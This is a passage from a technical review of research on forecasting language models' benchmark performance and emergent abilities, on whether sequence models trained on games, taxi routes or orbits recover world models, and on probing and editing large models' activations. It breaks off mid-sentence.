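A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation, most of which are not among the listed options. As a model improves, it may give more probability to the correct option and also to a tempting wrong one. Here is an invented example with two options:

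| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Correct option's share | 67% | 45% |
| Brier score, summed over both options | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option five times as much probability as the smaller model does, but it still gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong option even more. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of both options.

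Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. About 40% did when the score was the correct option's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

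The Brier score did not restore predictability, because it too depends on how much probability the wrong options get. This qualifies the same group's argument from 2023. They rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score and the jumps disappeared, but removing a jump from a curve does not necessarily make the next point easier to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole exam, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct option. But they did not test this by forecasting whole-exam scores, and some forecasts of averages have worked. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecasts the log-probability of the correct answer on each of 17 tasks, converts each forecast into an accuracy, and then combines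 the accuracies into a score for a larger suite. For a model left out of the fitting, the forecast score was 0.3837 and the actual score was 0.3865. Errors on different tasks can offset one another in such an average, so an accurate forecast of it doesn't mean that each task was predictable.

Another approach borrows from the design of human exams. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z, along with a number d for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

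θ = a · log(compute) + b

probability of a correct answer = σ(d(θ − z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The more widely a test's questions vary in difficulty, the more gradually the total score rises with compute. Truong and colleagues applied the method to 6,612 checkpoints and found that, once they knew the difficulty of each question, 50 questions per benchmark gave estimates at least about as reliable as those from the usual approach. Estimating difficulty requires results from existing models, so the method helps little with questions that no model can yet answer.

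### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often performance on a single task follows a simple curve. They went back to the results of Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on 46 tasks. Gadre's team had related performance y to the loss x by a formula of the form:

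y = a · e^(cx) + b

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted it well. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five patterns, only one of which (breakthrough) is the sudden jump that people usually call emergence. On breakthrough tasks, performance stayed flat and then rose in an S-shape. Forecasts can also fail because performance gets worse as the loss improves (inverse scaling), changes direction along the way (nonmonotonic), improves but with a lot of scatter (noisy), or shows no clear trend.

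The text used to measure the loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured the loss on web text, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner than the C4 models, but measuring it on computer code reversed the order.

Trends also did not always carry over from one study to another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and the trends differed noticeably on three. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the trend changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend only because the models it tested covered too narrow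 a range of losses.

That last case is a reason not to read 39% as the share of all abilities that are predictable. A task that is too hard for every model in a study will show no trend, but larger models might reveal a curve. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. On the other hand, the 18 successes are curves that fitted known results, which is easier than predicting new ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar divide in the wider literature, where accuracy often follows a simple law when one team controls the whole training process, but the law often breaks down across models that different teams trained differently.

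### Fine-tuning small models

An ability is hardest to forecast when every existing model is at chance on the task. To get information from such models, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned them, training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt, so the ability shows up in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples raise that loss further.

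Like Du and colleagues, Snell and colleagues tie performance to a threshold in the pre-training loss. They treat the rise below it as a straight line:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the loss, E the threshold, B the score at chance and A the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Researchers fine-tune small models on samples of different sizes, fit the constants in both formulas, and then reduce D to the few examples that fit in a prompt. The value of E at that D is the predicted loss at which a model without fine-tuning will start to beat chance.

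They tried this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version to forecast when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would succeed. On all four tasks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how early they could have forecast successfully. On MMLU, the forecast worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model used, and on GSM8K with 3.9 times less. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the figures were only 1.9 and 2.3.

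An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in predicted model size. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues forecast when models like Meta's LLaMA 2 would start to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss about 0.15 below that model's. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters, more than four times as many, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has checked this forecast, since that would take a much larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data.

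The OpenLLaMA results were also forecasts only in a limited sense, because the larger models already existed and the researchers kept their scores out of the fitting. Still, all the small models were near chance without fine-tuning, which makes this a harder problem than the one OpenAI solved for GPT-4. OpenAI's forecast spanned a 1,000-fold gap in compute, but it covered only problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

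Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may teach the small model something it lacked, or bring out an ability it already had but did not show. The forecast works the same way in either case, so its success doesn't show whether the larger model has acquired something new.

### Giving small models hints

Hints serve the same purpose without any further training. Van Adrichem and colleagues make a test easier by revealing part of the solution, measure how much each model's accuracy rises, and use the pattern to predict what a larger model will do with no help. They tried three kinds of hints:

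- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the beginning of a worked solution.
- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with some of its words blanked out.
- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token the tested model writes. The program adds the two models' scores for every possible next token, giving the stronger model's scores a weight of H.

For every kind, H is the hint level, and H = 0 means the original test. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, even in models that scored near zero without help. More help also had much the same effect as more scale. The formula that combines the two is:

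accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the exam method. F is the floor for weak models, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve (L is not the loss here). The three β values set how much compute and hints matter and where the rise begins.

Suppose the floor is 0, the curve runs from 0 to 1, and the fitted values are β₁ = 2, β₂ = 4 and β₃ = −47. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would get about 0.1% with no hint, which most tests would record as zero. At a hint level of 1.5, it would get 27%. The formula also gives 27% for a model with 10²³ FLOPs and no hint, because 1.5 units of hint add as much inside the brackets as a thousandfold increase in compute. The researchers can therefore measure the small model's accuracy at many hint levels, fit the constants, and then set H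 to 0 and C to 23 to predict the larger model's accuracy without a hint.

With logit mixing and Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, the hint-based forecast of the 10²³-FLOP model's GSM8K score was within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models of up to 10²² FLOPs. Across the five model families and three tests of varying difficulty that van Adrichem and colleagues studied, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. For the families other than Delphi, the researchers used truncation and masking.

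The forecasts needed several training runs at each size because success can depend on the random seed, as Baherwani and colleagues also observed. The average error for Delphi was 3.3 points with three seeds at every compute budget below 10²³ FLOPs, compared with 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget.

As with fine-tuning, the target model already existed when the researchers designed the method. Delphi was also the only one of the five families built for studying scale, with a single training recipe throughout. The main results exclude cases where every model in a family scored zero on the original test. A method meant to warn of new abilities should also be able to predict that an ability will not appear at the next size, but these results provide little evidence of whether this one can.

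### Comparing a model with an expert

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also start from worked solutions. They run the model over an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each token, without having it solve the problem itself. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step from the steps before it.

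From these predictions they calculate 80 different measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable ones. Some measures give extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. A few of the 80 will match past scores by luck, so to choose one for a forecast, they fit each measure to the first part of the available training history and check which best predicts the rest.

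They tested the method on checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used only the first 80,000 training steps to forecast the model's final accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute.

The errors varied a good deal across benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the new method was off by 0.3 points and the loss-based forecast by 9.4. On ARC Easy, the new method was off by 4.9 points and the loss-based forecast by 0.1. The new method had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, so its main advantage was avoiding large misses. All ten are multiple-choice tests, and the forecasts covered a single training run, so Patel and colleagues leave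 open whether the method can predict from a small model what a larger one will do.

### Warning signs inside the network

A developer who can't predict an ability before training might still see signs during training that it is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for early signs of induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Induction heads depend on a head that forms earlier and attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed, and recorded when each type of head appeared.

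The ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed. The previous-token head crossed a fixed level about 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the 30 runs crossed it almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The training loss predicted the order equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

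To check that the alarm did not simply go off in every run, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on text with no repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule in writing before applying it to new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

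Howe also tried to break the rule, and succeeded twice. In a language where the previous token is useful in its own right, the head formed even in models that could never learn to copy, and all ten of them set off a false alarm. Requiring an early trace of copying behaviour at the same time removed the false alarms. And when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, which are settings that control how training adjusts the parameters, the gap between alarm and ability grew about 2.3 times. What stayed roughly constant was the proportion, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way to the ability:

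time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

If the alarm came at step 5,000, the forecast would be step 5,950. This version passed a further test on five new runs with a learning rate Howe had not used before.

In these models the ability appeared abruptly, at a time that varied with the seed but was predictable. By contrast, performance on the noisy tasks in Lourie and colleagues' analysis improved without a sharp jump but was hard to forecast. Suddenness and unpredictability are therefore separate properties, though the 2022 definition of emergence combines them.

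The method is far from usable on the largest models. Researchers knew the precursor of induction heads in advance, but nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that developers worry about. A company also trains its largest model only once, without comparison runs in which the ability can't form. Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before the copying ability in public checkpoints from three families of larger models, but with one run per configuration, he could confirm only this order. He couldn't test whether the precursor predicts differences between seeds.

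### Abilities without a test and long agent tasks

All of these methods start from an ability that somebody has already named and measured. Fine-tuning requires training examples, Howe's alarm requires a known precursor, and hints and expert comparisons require worked solutions. None of them would reveal an ability nobody had thought to test for. The loss forecast doesn't fill this gap, because it predicts how well a model will do on text as a whole but not which skills will account for the improvement.

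Most of the forecasts also concern base models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites research in which models with similar training compute scored very differently after further training. An accurate forecast for a base model may therefore be of little use for predicting the performance of a reasoning model that a developer makes from it.

Performance is harder to forecast on long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One common method predicts the probability of the correct answer from compute, and then accuracy from that probability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, made a related kind of forecast without training any new models, by fitting a single law to about 100 public ones. For the first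 method, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious what should replace the correct answer's probability when a test asks for working code. Agent tasks are even further from having a single correct answer, since many different sequences of actions can succeed. Snell and colleagues add that forecasting by fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills.

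Some researchers have extrapolated agent scores directly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) checks several methods against past results, then applies the most suitable one to three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (AI research). This kind of forecast extends a trend among leading models that already have scores, so, like OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, it is difficult to apply to tasks that models can't yet do.

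Van Adrichem and colleagues propose adapting hints to agents by replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish the task, but they have not tried it. Repeating a task until a weak model succeeds by luck worked for short questions, but quickly becomes too expensive for agents. They estimate that one attempt by a leading model at a simulated cyberattack designed by the UK's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000, so measuring a success rate of one in a thousand would cost millions of dollars.

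## Small worlds with known rules: what a sequence predictor recovers

An accurate forecast of a model's scores doesn't show whether the model reasons by a general procedure or by shortcuts. This is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody can write down all the rules of the world that the text describes. In a small artificial world, such as a board game, researchers can calculate the true state at every step and check whether a model trained only on sequences of moves has recovered it. An internal representation of the states and rules behind the data is called a world model.

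### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly give each disc's current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player put a disc. The data did not specify that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that start with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still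 predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

This shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The probe was a small neural network, so it may have computed some of the positions on the board itself.

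Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board by editing it. They stopped the network partway through its calculation, picked a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe read a different colour there, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the network relies on its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited network averaged 2.68 errors when its predictions were compared with those moves, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, they edited boards that no legal game can reach, so the network couldn't have memorised the answers, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The edits therefore show that the network's choice of moves depends on its representation of the board, which the probes alone could not show.

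Li and colleagues had less success with linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations and were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. Probing for colour works less well because whether "mine" means black or white reverses every turn, which a weighted sum can't handle.

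A linear probe can do very little calculation of its own, so this result also makes it less likely that the probe, rather than the model, was working out the board. It also made the edits simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's colour by adding a single direction to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The network doesn't rely only on the board, though. From about the middle of the game, it often worked out the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, leaving 0.11 errors on average, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several methods at once.

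The finding extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, worked out when a very low error rate like Othello-GPT's is by itself evidence of a world model.

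They considered worlds with a finite number of states, in which each token leads from one state to a definite next state. They say a model recovers such a world if, from every state, it can produce all the sequences that the rules allow and no others. They proved that a model does this exactly when it is right about which tokens are allowed next after every valid sequence. A sequence is allowed only if every step in it is allowed, so a model that is right about every step is right about every sequence. Conversely, a model that is right about every sequence must be right about each next step. The definition concerns only what the model can produce, not how it works inside.

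The equivalence does not hold if prediction is only nearly exact. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and continues until the board is full. A player can drop a disc into any column that still has room. Their example model ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7.

With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards. No column is full in 1,000⁷ of them. The share of boards on which every move is legal is therefore:

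(1,000/1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

The model is right on more than 99% of boards without any information about them, because the state of the board rarely affects which moves are legal.

Telling two boards apart may take a long sequence of moves. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and the first column has 10 discs on one board and 990 on the other, with all other columns empty. The same next moves are legal on both boards. The shortest sequence that separates them is eleven more discs dropped into the first column, which is legal only on the board with 10. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, guarantees that some sequence will separate any two different states, but not that it will be short.

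Vafa and colleagues based two tests on this idea. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same street corner, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after one sequence but not the other. Precision is the share of the continuations the model distinguishes in this way that are in fact legal from only one of the states.

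A model needs to pass both the compression test and the distinction test. The model that ignores the Connect-4 board would score perfectly on the compression test, because it treats all boards alike, but its recall on the distinction test is zero.

### The street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides. Each sequence gave the start and destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "east". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained models on three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

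By the usual measures, the models did very well. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, for trips it had not seen in training. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
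| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Like exact match, the compression test can give a low score to a model that rarely errs. For each pair of routes, the researchers sample 30 continuations and fail the model if any contains a turn that the model allows after one route but not after the other. A turn counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%. If each continuation has 50 turns and the model is inconsistent on one turn in a thousand, it would pass only about 22% of the time (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰).

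To test whether occasional random errors could explain the results, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their program used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that left the intersection heading east, and streets that would need bridges to pass over others. For comparison, they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just random.

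They also tested the models with detours, replacing some of each model's turns with random legal turns. Without detours, the shortest-path model reached its destination by a valid route 99% of the time. Its success rate fell to 69% when they replaced 1% of turns, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced half the turns.

The model that handled detours best therefore also produced the map with the impossible streets, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile. The training data matter too, because shortest paths contain no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

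Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello-GPT. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, so the original finding holds up under the stricter tests. The network that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same measures. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, only 5% of the championship network's games remained legal throughout, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

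The championship network also had far less data, about 110,000 games instead of 20 million, so the comparison can't separate the kind of data from the amount. That makes it hard to tell whether language models are at a disadvantage because people write with a purpose and not at random. The taxi results suggest that the amount of data isn't all that matters. The routes with traffic outnumbered the plain shortest paths by about ten to one, but the model trained on them did no better on compression.

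### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses. This is enough to predict where a planet will be, but it doesn't explain why. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would go beyond Kepler's laws and learn something like Newton's law.

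A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, made predictions that explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet stays where it is.

They then tested how the network generalised from a small amount of new information. They reasoned that if it had organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, it should quickly learn other quantities that depend on them. They fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

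A larger version of the test used 10,000 simulated systems and a program that searched for a formula matching the network's predicted forces. The search was run on five samples of systems and produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of the planet's mass and did not include distance. The search found the correct law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions.

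Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of heuristics instead of one law. The training task did little to favor one law, because the simulated planets don't pull on one another. Every orbit is therefore an ellipse, which a network can predict from its geometry without representing force.

They similarly found that when they fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it produced had the same legal moves as the true one. The network had apparently kept enough of the board to find the legal moves, which was all its original training required.

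### Changing the training or the test

Two papers from February 2026 responded to the orbit experiment. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa and colleagues' training setup made Newton's law hard to learn. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions are no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Without an accurate measure of distance, it can't calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned which positions were close together. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was four blurred clouds of points.

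They trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to tolerate such errors, and they then predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

Even so, a network that could see the last 100 positions learned Kepler's description. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

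Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The only unknown on the right is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, a network restricted to two positions must therefore compute something equivalent to the force. This makes the result less surprising, since the restriction builds in an important fact about Newtonian physics. The networks that received more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's description.

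In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the test instead, because fine-tuning changes the network and may destroy the knowledge that researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before fine-tuning it. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. After fine-tuning, the network's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had computed much of what the first probe needed to estimate the force.

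Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the network's representations of speed and distance. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, unlike in the original training data. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, their networks predicted badly, and probes for energy found almost no trace of it. A fine-tuned version still predicted the energy fairly well, presumably because it learned to do so during fine-tuning.

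The orbit network therefore contained more information about force than the strange formulas suggested. But this evidence comes from probes, which, as in Othello, do not show whether the network uses the information. Neither team edited the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. The original result still matters in practice because developers often adapt models by fine-tuning, and here fine-tuning failed to make use of the information about force that the network already had.

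In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't need to condense the past into a summary of the current state. They add a second training objective, in which the model must predict its next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that a model that meets both objectives perfectly must carry, in its current internal state, everything from the past that helps predict the future. In their experiments, the added objective led to more compact representations and better planning.

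Changes to training can also improve the Manhattan results, so at least some of the earlier failures depended on the training method. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several turns at once raised its compression score, and that a further change made its routes more robust to detours.

### When hidden variables can be recovered

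These experiments do not explain why a network sometimes finds the true state and sometimes learns something else that predicts equally well. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) study this mathematically. They assume that hidden variables generate the data, and ask when a network trained on the data will recover those variables.

A model can fit the data well without recovering the true hidden variables. Any set of continuous hidden variables can be converted, without losing information, into independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve. Rotating these variables changes their values but not their overall distribution. Converting them back gives a different set of hidden variables that explains the data just as well as the true one.

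Something else must favour the true variables, and Zhang and colleagues propose simplicity. Computers store all data as bits, and Zhang and colleagues write each bit as +1 or −1. Any function of the bits is then a sum of terms, each a number times a product of bits. The function's degree is the largest number of bits in any one term, so 3x₁ + x₂x₃ has degree 2. They assume that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree. This is still an assumption, although earlier experiments found that many kinds of networks tend towards low-degree functions.

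With a single task, working out the hidden variables first never gives a simpler solution than going straight to the answer. With many tasks, a network can work them out once and reuse them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is the simpler option if:

total reduction in degree across all tasks > d²

Here d is the number of hidden bits. If d is 10 and knowing the hidden bits lowers the degree of each task by 2, more than 50 tasks are enough. Under further conditions, including that most tasks are simple functions of the hidden variables, the simplest solution recovers the true variables or something close to them. The result also depends on the network's architecture.

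The theory fits the experiments fairly well, although Zhang and colleagues didn't design it to explain them. Predicting legal moves in Othello involves up to 60 tasks, one for each square, that all depend on the same board. Predicting an orbit involves only one kind of task, which can be done with geometry. Predicting ordinary text involves a huge variety of tasks, which should favour shared representations, but nobody has shown that such text meets the theorem's conditions.

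### From small models to large ones

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can build a model of the world that produced them. It doesn't show that large language models have done this for the world that people write about. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, note that Othello-GPT was trained on millions of games from a very small world, and that even the largest collections of text may not cover the real world nearly as densely. Each square on the board also had its own token, whereas text has no fixed set of tokens for the positions of objects in a room. A detailed world model may also take a lot of computation, and Yildirim and Paul expect language models to use a partial one when that is enough for the task.

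The failures of small models are also uncertain evidence about large language models, because the orbit network saw only coordinates, while a language model has read many explanations of Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and the true force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining numbers. Most of the answers were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so they presumably failed to recognise that it applied, or to carry out hundreds of calculations correctly.

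General-purpose models for other kinds of data can show a similar gap. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tested models that predict missing values in tables. They filled in physical measurements well but showed no sign of using the rule that the units in a physical law must match.

Vafa and colleagues' compression and distinction tests can be applied to large language models if the puzzle is small enough. In 2024 the researchers gave several models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same seating plans possible, and asked whether further statements could be true. Its answers were consistent in only 21% of the situations. With five statements per situation, that would mean about 73% consistency on each statement if the errors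 were independent. GPT-4 could therefore solve the puzzles reliably without keeping a consistent record of which seating plans were still possible.

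## Inside large models: how answers are computed

In the seating puzzles, Vafa and colleagues could judge GPT-4 only by its answers. To find out how a large model arrives at an answer, researchers have to study its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on while the model processes a text. They can read the activations, or change them and see how the output is affected.

### Reading activations and changing them

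Researchers usually read activations with probes. As in the Othello experiments, a successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a trained listener can tell from a person's accent where they grew up, but the person doesn't use their accent to remember this. Barez and colleagues urge the same caution about the many kinds of information that researchers found in networks during a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019.

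In the second method, intervention, researchers change some of the activations partway through the network, as in the edits to Othello-GPT's board. They may set a neuron to zero, copy in activations from a different text, or replace the pattern for one concept with the pattern for another. Almost any large change can make an answer wrong, so a wrong answer proves little. But if replacing the pattern for X with the pattern for Y produces the answer that would be right for Y, the model's answer depends on that pattern.

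*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes an experiment in which a model used a representation for one task but not for another, although it was readable from the activations in both. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and they could read "Spanish" from the activations whatever they asked the model to do. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have used other information about the language for that task.

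### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

The best-known probing study of a large model is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Meta's Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates and each person's year of death. For names outside the training set, the probes on the 70-billion-parameter version reached an R² of 0.91 for places and 0.84 for people, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The predicted locations formed a recognisable map of the world. They concluded that the model had the "basic ingredients of a world model". The probes were much less accurate for places within New York City, with an R² of 0.36.

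Gurnee and Tegmark also saw that their method could be flawed, because the model might represent only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn each country's location from its training examples. To check, they left one country at a time out of those examples. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

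Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested whether a map like this requires a language model. He used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. The vectors contain geographical clues that do not resemble a map. For example, the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", while the names of western places were closer to the names of American universities.

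Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries did better still:

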